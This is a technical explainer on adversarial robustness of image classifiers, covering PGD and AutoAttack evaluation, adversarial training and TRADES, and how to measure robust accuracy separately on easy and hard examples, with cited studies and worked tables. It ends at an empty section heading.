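# The robust accuracy gap between easy and hard examples, and whether adversarial training can narrow it

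## What are robust accuracy and adversarial training?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They usually report it as one number, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. The robust accuracy gap is the difference, in percentage points, between robust accuracy on easy images, which models usually get right, and on hard images, which they tend to get wrong or learn late.

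### A small change to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a model give the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then classified the photograph as a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

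Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can fool a model by using a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε times n times the average size of a weight. Each pixel changes only slightly, but an image has thousands of pixels, and every shift moves the total in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so robustness to noise is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker.

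The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much the attacker can change an image. Most work on image classifiers measures a perturbation δ by its l-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The attacker can therefore alter every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a CIFAR-10 pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers settled on budgets of this size so that the true label should stay the same for every permitted image.

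### Finding the perturbation

An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute its loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along the sign of that gradient. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Each step follows the formula

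$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where x^t is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection back into the box.

Despite its name, the projected gradient descent attack increases the loss. If a pixel's value is 120 and the budget is 8, the attack can move it anywhere from 112 to 128. It starts at a random point in this range, such as 125, and moves in steps of 2. If the loss rises with the pixel's value, the first step moves it to 127. The second would move it to 129, so the projection clips it to 128. If the gradient's sign then flips because other pixels have changed too, the next step moves the value back to 126. The attack updates all the pixels at once in this way, and implementations also keep each one between 0 and 255.

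Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for this norm. However, measured robust accuracy still depends on the strength of the attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

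PGD can also fail outright. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has nothing to climb. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to guard against such failures. It combines four attacks:

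- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another defence had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the improved PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under the full ensemble.

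Croce and Hein also noticed that two attacks can reach similar robust accuracy on a model while succeeding on different images. This matters when comparing groups of images, because a single attack that fails on one kind of image would make the model look more robust on that kind than it is. The average robust accuracy might be off by only a few points while the figures for easy and hard images are off by much more.

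Robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper bound on the true value, because a different attack might succeed on images where this one failed. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice nobody does it for large models. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving for some images that no perturbation within the budget can fool the model. Occasionally the two bounds are close. For one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%. But the upper bound can be much too high. Croce and colleagues lowered one model's measured robust accuracy from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack thirty times.

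AutoAttack is thus a strict test, but no longer the strictest. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that it gives no way to check how close its result is to the worst case. Their own attack ensembles matched or beat it on 10 of 13 defences in the l-infinity norm. They also object to testing at a single perturbation budget, ε. Each image the model classifies correctly has a margin, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly and whose margin is larger than ε. At ε = 8/255, images with margins of 1/255 and 7/255 are therefore counted equally as failures.

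### Training on the attack

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on clean images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. For n training images, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The attacker solves the maximization inside the sum, while the trainer solves the minimization outside it. Mądry and colleagues combined these two problems in this formula. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained networks on one-step attacks. On MNIST, this cut the error under the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. However, Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks had no robustness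 to PGD, a stronger attack.

In each training step, the program draws a small batch of images and runs PGD on each of them against the current network. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. The program then computes the average loss on the perturbed images and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The attack starts afresh on the next batch because the network has changed. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is the right one to follow when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still falls steadily, which is the evidence that the procedure works.

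Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on clean images. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed artificial data on which a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others agree with it only weakly. Any classifier that uses the weak features well enough to reach 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

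A widely used variant, TRADES, makes this trade-off adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into the share of images that the model already gets wrong and the share that it gets right but would classify differently after some perturbation of size ε or less. Their training loss therefore has one term for accuracy on clean images and another, with an adjustable weight, that penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. On CIFAR-10, increasing that weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

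Both methods remain in use. The four main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes PGD training and TRADES among its baselines.

### Robust overfitting

Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set can fall while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness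 in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a different failure, catastrophic overfitting, which affects training with one-step attacks and makes robust accuracy against multi-step attacks drop abruptly to nearly zero.

The usual remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. With a smaller network, this gave 46.9% robust error on the test set, almost the same as the 46.7% they would have got by using the test set itself to choose the version. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping when used on their own.

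Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the 43.4% robust error that TRADES had reported, so much of the apparent progress since 2017 came from when researchers stopped training. A claimed gain on hard images should therefore be compared with a baseline that also stopped early. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

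### Equal averages, different images

In adversarial training, "worst case" refers to the perturbations of a single image. The training objective takes the maximum loss over those perturbations and then averages it across images, so it gives no extra weight to the images on which the model does worst.

Lowering the worst-case loss on one CIFAR-10 image by 0.3 reduces the training objective by the same amount whatever the loss was before, but it doesn't always make the image robust. With cross-entropy loss, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 41% to 55%, and the image becomes robust. A fall from 3.0 to 2.7 raises that probability only from 5% to 7%, which is still too low to be the top prediction among ten classes.

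Robust accuracy is also an average, and so is the score used to decide when to stop training early. The four models below are invented, and each is tested on the same 100 images, 50 easy and 50 hard.

| Model | Easy images still correct under attack | Hard images still correct under attack | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 80 points |
| B | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50% | 20 points |
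| C | 49 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 54% | 88 points |
| D | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 35% | 50 points |

A and B have the same overall robust accuracy, but B protects four times as many hard images. C has higher robust accuracy than A, but the entire gain is on the easy half. D has a narrower gap than A only because it does worse on easy images. Distinguishing these cases requires reporting robust accuracy on the hard half alongside the overall figure and the gap, using a strong attack and a difficulty ranking that does not come from the model being tested. The question is whether adversarial training can raise robust accuracy on the hard half or mostly protects examples that were already easy.

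## How is the gap between easy and hard examples measured?

To measure the gap, researchers must measure how large a perturbation each test image withstands, and must also sort the images into an easy group and a hard group. The sorting causes more problems than the perturbation measurements, because a careless split can show a large gap or improvement where none exists.

### Margins and the robustness-perturbation curve

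For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the margin exactly. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum w·x + b and answers according to its sign. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give its distance from the decision boundary in the l-infinity norm as

$$m(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the weights. Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 1 and the sum for some input is 0.4. The margin is then 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. Shifting each of the three inputs by 0.1 in the worst direction lowers the sum by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, which brings it exactly to zero.

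The robustness-perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. For n test images,

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[m_i > \varepsilon\right]$$

where m_i is the margin of image i, or zero if the model already gets the image wrong. The indicator in the sum equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0 the curve gives clean accuracy, and at 8/255 it gives the figure that CIFAR-10 leaderboards publish. It drops each time ε reaches another image's margin, so the whole curve displays the whole distribution of margins.

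Göpfert and colleagues distinguish this kind of curve from one that counts every image whose answer changes, whether or not the original answer was right. The distinction matters for hard images because a network may misclassify an odd-looking dog as a cat and give the same answer under any small perturbation. The image is far from a decision boundary, but the network's accuracy on it is zero at every perturbation budget.

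Drawing a separate curve for each group shows whether the small margins belong to easy or hard images, which a single curve for all the images does not. Suppose a model's margins, in units of 1/255, are 4, 10, 12 and 14 on four easy images, and 0, 2, 5 and 9 on four hard ones.

| Budget | Easy images still correct | Hard images still correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 25 points |
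| 8/255 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50 points |
| 16/255 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 points |

Every row uses the same model, so a gap means little unless the perturbation budget is reported with it. If the budget is large enough for the attack to succeed on every example, the gap is zero.

The choice of norm can also affect how images rank by distance to the decision boundary. With a linear classifier, the ranking stays the same because switching norms multiplies every distance by the same constant, but with a curved boundary the ranking can change. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at equal Euclidean distance from a parabola and found that their l-infinity distances differed.

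For deep networks, researchers estimate the margin with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, rather than any such perturbation within a fixed budget. Scionis and colleagues adapted AutoAttack's version of PGD to do this. Their attack estimates an initial radius from the gradient, then shrinks the radius after each success and widens it after each failure. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the margin, so the estimated curve lies on or above the true one.

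To lower the estimate of the perturbation needed to fool a model, Scionis and colleagues run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest successful perturbation. They measure computation in queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. They build their ensembles of attacks greedily, at each step giving more queries to whichever attack improves the estimate most per query added, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. They chose these allocations on 17 models and checked them on 13 others, where the ensembles came almost as close to the best result of the full pool of attacks as they had on the first 17. Model rankings depended heavily on the query limit. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places under the Euclidean norm when the limit varied.

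### What makes an example hard?

An image's margin depends on the particular model. Researchers sort images into easy and hard halves using a difficulty score, and the available scores measure different things.

The simplest measure counts the network's mistakes on each image. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the image's score goes up by 1 if the network gets it wrong. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this count, called the accumulated 0-1 loss, and stops at epoch 90, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate. An image that the network gets right from epoch 5 onwards scores 4, while one that it gets right only from epoch 80 scores 79. A high score means that the network learned the image late or kept forgetting it.

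The error-vector norm, or EL2N, needs only the early part of training. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, the 2021 paper that introduced it, defines the error vector as the predicted class probabilities minus the correct answer, written as a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. *Data Pruning* (2026) gives the score as

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_t(x_i) - y_i\rVert_2$$

where f_t(x_i) is the network's probability vector at step t, y_i is the correct answer in the form just described, and the average runs over several random initialisations. With three classes, a prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an error-vector norm of 0.37 if the first class is correct. A prediction of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has a norm of 1.21. The score therefore separates a confident mistake from a near miss, which a count of mistakes can't do at a single point in training.

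*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) reports that EL2N approximates the size of the loss gradient within the first few epochs, and that training on CIFAR-10 without the half of the images with the lowest EL2N scores did not reduce test accuracy. A replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), largely confirmed the work but found that, contrary to the original paper's claim, gradient norms computed before any training were no better than random selection for choosing which images to keep.

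Both scores usually describe images that the network trains on. The consistency score, or C-score, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, introduced, instead measures how often networks classify an image correctly when they have never trained on it:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_n}\,\Pr\left[f(x;\,D_n\setminus\{(x,y)\}) = y\right]$$

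D_n is a random training set of n images, and the outer average runs over different values of n. A high C-score means an easy image. Estimating it separately for each CIFAR-10 image would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead used each network to score every image missing from its training set, so they needed only 2,000 networks for each of nine training-set sizes. The lowest-ranked images included some that looked mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical. Networks trained on 90% of the data still classified some of these correctly less often than chance.

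The memorization value compares the same image inside and outside the training set. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, take it from earlier work and define it as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i) = \Pr_{f\leftarrow A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f\leftarrow A(D\setminus x_i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where A(D) means running the training algorithm A on the dataset D. If networks get an image right 95% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its value is 0.65. Xu and colleagues call a training image atypical when its value exceeds 0.15, which covers about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training set. A low value doesn't always mean an easy image, however. An image that networks get wrong even after training on it has a value of zero, just like one that they always get right.

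A test image has no memorization value, since no network trains on it. Xu and colleagues use an influence value instead, which is the drop in accuracy on a test image when a given training image is removed from the training set. A test image counts as atypical if at least one atypical training image of the same class has an influence above 0.15 on it. It counts as typical if no atypical training image of the same class has an influence above 0.02 on it and ordinarily trained networks classify it correctly at least 80% of the time. Many images fall into neither group. Because the two groups come from the ends of the ranking, the gap between them will tend to be larger than a gap between halves.

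Finally, some reweighting methods count the steps that PGD needs to fool a model, and use the count to set training weights. The count is a rough proxy for the margin. If the attack starts at the clean image and moves each pixel by at most α per step, success after k steps shows that the margin is no larger than kα. All images still classified correctly after the last step tie for easiest. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) attribute a similar count to Stock and Cisse, but replace it with the size of the smallest perturbation they could find, which was generally more accurate but 10 to 100 times slower to compute.

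These scores are defined differently but mostly agree. Carlini and colleagues compared five measures, including the margin, the confidence of an ensemble and the effect of retraining, and found strong correlations on four datasets. There were exceptions, however. Models classified handwritten 1s in MNIST with very high confidence, yet small perturbations turned those 1s into other digits. Such images are easy by a learning-based score but hard by PGD steps. Sorting examples by PGD steps also partly guarantees a gap in robust accuracy, because the score already measures robustness. Learning-based scores are more useful here because they can be used to test whether the images that networks learn late are also the fragile ones.

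### Sorting a model by its own results

If a model has 50% robust accuracy, we could define the easy half of the test set as the images it classifies correctly under attack, and the hard half as the rest. The easy half would then have a robust accuracy of 100% and the hard half 0%. Any model with 50% robust accuracy would give the same 100-point gap, so the gap contains no information about the images.

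The problem becomes worse when someone compares two models. Suppose that all images are equally hard, and that each has a 50% chance of being classified correctly under attack in any training run. A researcher trains a network, labels the images it classifies correctly under attack as easy and the rest as hard, and finds a gap of 100 points. She then trains a second network with a new method that has no effect. This network classifies half of the images in each group correctly under attack, so the gap is zero. Robust accuracy seems to have risen from 0% to 50% on the hard images, but it fell from 100% to 50% on the easy ones, and overall robust accuracy stayed at 50%.

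The effect remains even though real images differ in difficulty. For example, half of the images might be classified correctly under attack in 80% of runs, and the other half in 20%.

| Images | Easy and hard halves, split and tested on run A | Same split, tested on run B |
|---|---|---|
| All survive 50% of the time | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| Half survive 80% of the time, half 20% | 100% and 0% | 68% and 32% |

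In the second row the true gap is 60 points. Run A shows 100, and a useless new method would appear to lift the hard half from 0% to 32%. Run B shows only 36 points, because one run sorts a fifth of the images into the wrong half. In general, if image i survives with probability p_i, runs are independent and the mean of these probabilities is p̄, the expected gap on a fresh run is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

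In the example, this is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. When all images are equally hard, the variance and the gap are both zero.

Splitting examples into easy and hard by the tested model's own results exaggerates the gap, and splitting them by a single independent run understates it. Averaging each example's score over many runs, using other models or at least other training seeds, brings the measured gap closer to the true one.

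Averaging a difficulty score over five training runs does not fully settle which images count as hard. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10 and computed a range of difficulty scores. They averaged each score over five runs, split the images into an easy half and a hard half, and repeated the procedure with another five runs. Between 5% and 20% of the images moved from one half to the other, depending on the score. Scores generally varied more from run to run for hard images than for easy ones.

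Some of this noise can come from the scoring itself. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined difficulty labels in reinforcement learning for language models, which depend on how often a model's sampled answers to a problem are correct. With 32 samples per problem, labelling the same model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement as labelling separately trained models. Similarly, an attack on an image classifier that starts from random points can give a different result for a borderline image each time.

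A split based on several architectures is safer than one based on many seeds of a single architecture, because seeds alone may not make the split independent enough. Jiang and colleagues found that how quickly a network learns an image correlates very well with the image's C-score, but Carlini and colleagues rejected a score based on learning order because it changed with the network's architecture. The results of Kwok and colleagues fit both observations. One underlying dimension accounts for most of the variation among scores, but changing the architecture shifts the difficulty of many individual images by more than chance would explain.

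Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their scores from ordinary training, so the groups did not depend on the adversarially trained networks they tested. Lee and colleagues were less consistent. When they plotted accuracy on easy and hard training images over time, they chose the images separately for each model using that model's own scores. Those scores count mistakes up to epoch 90, so the hard group's low accuracy before then is partly a result of how the group was chosen, and the curves for different models describe different images. But when they studied MART, a training method that weights images by the network's confidence in the correct class, they suspected that this weighting would distort the network's own difficulty scores. They took the scores from a TRADES model instead, and robust accuracy was slightly higher, at 53.2% against 52.84%.

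### Narrowing the gap by levelling down

Even with an independent split, we still need to define what counts as an improvement. Suppose a model has 80% robust accuracy on the easy half and 20% on the hard half, and three new training methods produce the results below.

| Outcome | Easy half | Hard half | Overall | Gap | Hard half's share of robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points | 80% |
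| Easy half falls | 70% | 20% | 45% | 50 points | 73% |
| Both halves rise | 90% | 35% | 62.5% | 55 points | 87% |
| Only the easy half rises | 90% | 20% | 55% | 70 points | 89% |

If we rank methods only by the gap, the method that lowers robust accuracy on the easy half and leaves the hard half unchanged comes first. The method that improves both halves comes second, even though it correctly classifies 15 more of every 100 hard images under attack. Philosophers who write about equality use the term "levelling down" for narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

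The last column shows the share of failures that come from hard images. Among 100 test images, the starting model fails on 10 of the 50 easy ones and 40 of the 50 hard ones, so the hard half accounts for 80% of the robust error. Making the easy half perfectly robust would raise overall robust accuracy only from 50% to 60%, so any larger gain has to come from hard images. However, the share is a poor target for training, because it falls to 73% when the easy half gets worse and rises to 87% when both halves improve. The rise occurs because errors on easy images shrink by a larger proportion than errors on hard ones.

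### What a fair report contains

A fair report gives robust accuracy on each half, before and after the change in training, so readers can work out the gap, the average and the share of error. It also states which difficulty score was used and which models produced it, and it uses the same split for every method it compares. Easy and hard groups can also differ in their mix of classes. Lee and colleagues found that the classes in their groups were highly imbalanced, so a gap between such groups may partly reflect gaps between classes.

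The attack has to be strong on both the easy and the hard half of the images. One CIFAR-10 model that Lee and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 56.44% under PGD and 51.8% under adaptive auto attack, a stronger method that adapts its starting points. If all the additional failures were in the hard half, robust accuracy there would be 9.28 points lower than under PGD, twice the overall drop of 4.64 points. A gain of five points on hard images under PGD alone could therefore be an artefact of the attack.

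Measuring small gains also requires enough images and training runs. The hard half of the CIFAR-10 test set has 5,000 images. At 20% robust accuracy, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 points either way. Strong attacks take a lot of compute, so researchers often test on fewer images; Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 per model. With 500 images in the hard half, the interval widens to about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two methods on the same images usually reduces this error, but it doesn't reduce variation between training runs. Each method therefore needs to be trained with several seeds, in runs separate from those used to split the images into easy and hard halves.

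## How unevenly is robustness spread, before and after adversarial training?

Some images withstand much larger perturbations than others, and the fragile ones tend to be the same across classifiers. Adversarial training can widen or narrow the gap between easy and hard images, depending on the perturbation budget.

### How margins are distributed

Attacks give only an upper bound on an image's margin, but verifiers can bound it from both sides. A verifier is a program that determines whether any perturbation up to size ε can make the network misclassify a given image. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses verifiers to estimate each image's margin, which it calls the critical ε. If the verifier proves an image safe at 2/255 but finds a successful perturbation at 4/255, the critical ε lies between those values, and a query at 3/255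 halves the interval. Repeating this for many images gives a robustness distribution, which contains the same information as a robustness-perturbation curve for correctly classified images.

In the group's earlier measurements on MNIST networks, these distributions resembled a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the margin follows a bell curve, so images differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts. For example, if the median margin is 4/255 and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, about 16% of images have margins below 2/255, 16% above 8/255, and 2% above 16/255. The large margins raise the mean to 5.1/255, above the median.

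Other measurements suggest a different shape. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) tested whether approximate margins follow an ordinary, symmetric bell curve. The margins were consistent with a bell curve for 25 networks, but the test rejected it for nine. Passing the test doesn't establish the shape, and the exact margins of one MNIST network failed it even though they looked like a bell curve when plotted. The shape can also depend on which images are included. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between MNIST classes in most cases.

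Verification takes a lot of computation even for some fairly small networks, so the available margins for large adversarially trained models are estimates from attacks. Scionis and colleagues compared each of 20 CIFAR-10 models with an imaginary model whose margin on every image is the largest that any of the 20 achieved. They divided the area under each model's robustness-perturbation curve, which equals its average margin, by the area under the imaginary model's curve. The best model in the l-infinity norm reached 87.7%, so no single model was best on every image. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because taking the largest of 20 estimates favours any that are too high.

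The average margin is a poor guide to robustness on the hard half, because a model can have a large average margin by being robust on easy images far beyond the budget. In the same measurements, the model that reached 87.7% had a larger average margin than the next best, which reached 83.8%, but at 8/255 it classified fewer images correctly under attack (66.7% against 67.9%).

### Do the same images keep failing?

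Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, call an image attackable if a perturbation below a strict threshold changes the model's answer, and robust if only a perturbation above a second, much higher threshold changes it. An image is universally attackable or universally robust if it meets that definition for every model in a given set. They applied these definitions to undefended classifiers with different architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the one-step attack, the upper threshold was about eight times the lower one.

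They first checked whether the choice of attack affects which images look fragile. For each of three classifiers, they ranked the images by margin under the one-step attack and under five others, including PGD. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. Stronger attacks found smaller perturbations but left the images in much the same order. The order may be less stable on defended networks, where Croce and Hein noticed that attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images.

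Raina and Gales tested whether fragility carries over to a new model. For each of the three classifiers, they trained a small detector to predict whether an image was attackable from the classifier's internal representation of it. They combined the three predictions and tested them on new images and a fourth architecture, a wide residual network. They trained detectors for robust images in the same way. The baseline was the average confidence of the three original classifiers. The table gives F1 scores for margins measured by PGD. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the group) and recall (the share of the group that the detector flags).

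| Group to find | Dataset | Trained detector | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universally attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Universally attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.871 |
| Universally robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Universally robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.233 | 0.006 |

The high F1 scores for detecting attackable images are less impressive than they look, because flagging every image would score 2p/(1+p) if a share p were attackable, or 0.67 if half were. The trained detector also did only slightly better than average confidence. Universally robust images were much harder to detect, although the detector beat average confidence by more on them.

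Very few images were attackable on the fourth model but on none of the other three. When Raina and Gales tried to detect such images, their best F1 score was 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on CIFAR-100. They reported each score at the best threshold, so it can't be lower than the score for flagging every image. Such images therefore made up at most about 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.3% of the CIFAR-100 test set. If each of the four models had failed on a random half of the images, the figure would have been about 6%, though lower if each model failed on most images.

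The detector could also help choose images for adversarial training. Raina and Gales trained the fourth model further on attacked versions of the images that the detector ranked as most attackable. This made the model more robust than choosing images at random or by the model's own uncertainty. Attacking 40% of the available images was enough for a competitive gain. However, they measured robustness to PGD on the whole test set, so the gain may not have come from the attackable images.

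The fragile images are also largely the same from one adversarially trained network to another. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture but different random seeds, and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. They compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, the share of image pairs that the two networks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.85, so the networks agreed on about 92% of pairs. For two different architectures, a wide residual network and ResNet-18, it was 0.78, or agreement on 89% of pairs.

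A coefficient of 0.78 also means that about 89% of the images in one network's hard half are in the other's hard half, if the two sets of losses have a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling. The remaining 11% is consistent with the 5% to 20% of images that changed halves when Kwok and colleagues repeated their difficulty scores.

Dong and colleagues showed some of the images with the highest losses. They were difficult to recognise, and some may have been mislabelled. This suggests that part of the hard group is hard because of the data rather than any weakness in the networks. However, both networks had trained on the ranked images, so they could agree less on test images.

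Two networks can rank images similarly by fragility and still differ greatly in how many they classify robustly. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines this difference between networks trained from different random seeds. Measuring robustness therefore still requires several training seeds, even when the difficulty ranking is stable.

For text classifiers, by contrast, Raina and Gales found that two attacks barely agreed on which examples were easiest to attack. Their companion study, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), ranked film reviews and tweets by the smallest change in meaning that an attack needed to change the classifier's answer. The Spearman correlations between the two attacks' rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. A detector trained on one attack was no better than model confidence at finding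 texts attackable by the other.

Each of four text attacks fooled the models on 61% to 85% of the film reviews they had classified correctly, and at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. The attacks succeed on partly different reviews, which Raina and Gales attribute to their different rules about which words may be replaced and with what. A review may have a nearby adversarial version under one set of rules but none under another. The choice of attack therefore affects which examples count as fragile much more for text than for images.

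For language models, attack success is also uneven across prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) studied success rates when each prompt receives many attempts. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Yet the average success rate across prompts approaches 100% much more slowly, along a power law. The paper attributes this to a heavy-tailed distribution of p, in which a small fraction of prompts have extremely low success probabilities. When p is 10%, at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed, but when p is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that all 100 fail. Values of p can thus differ by orders of magnitude across prompts, although p measures the chance of success per attempt rather than the size of a perturbation.

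### The gap before and after training

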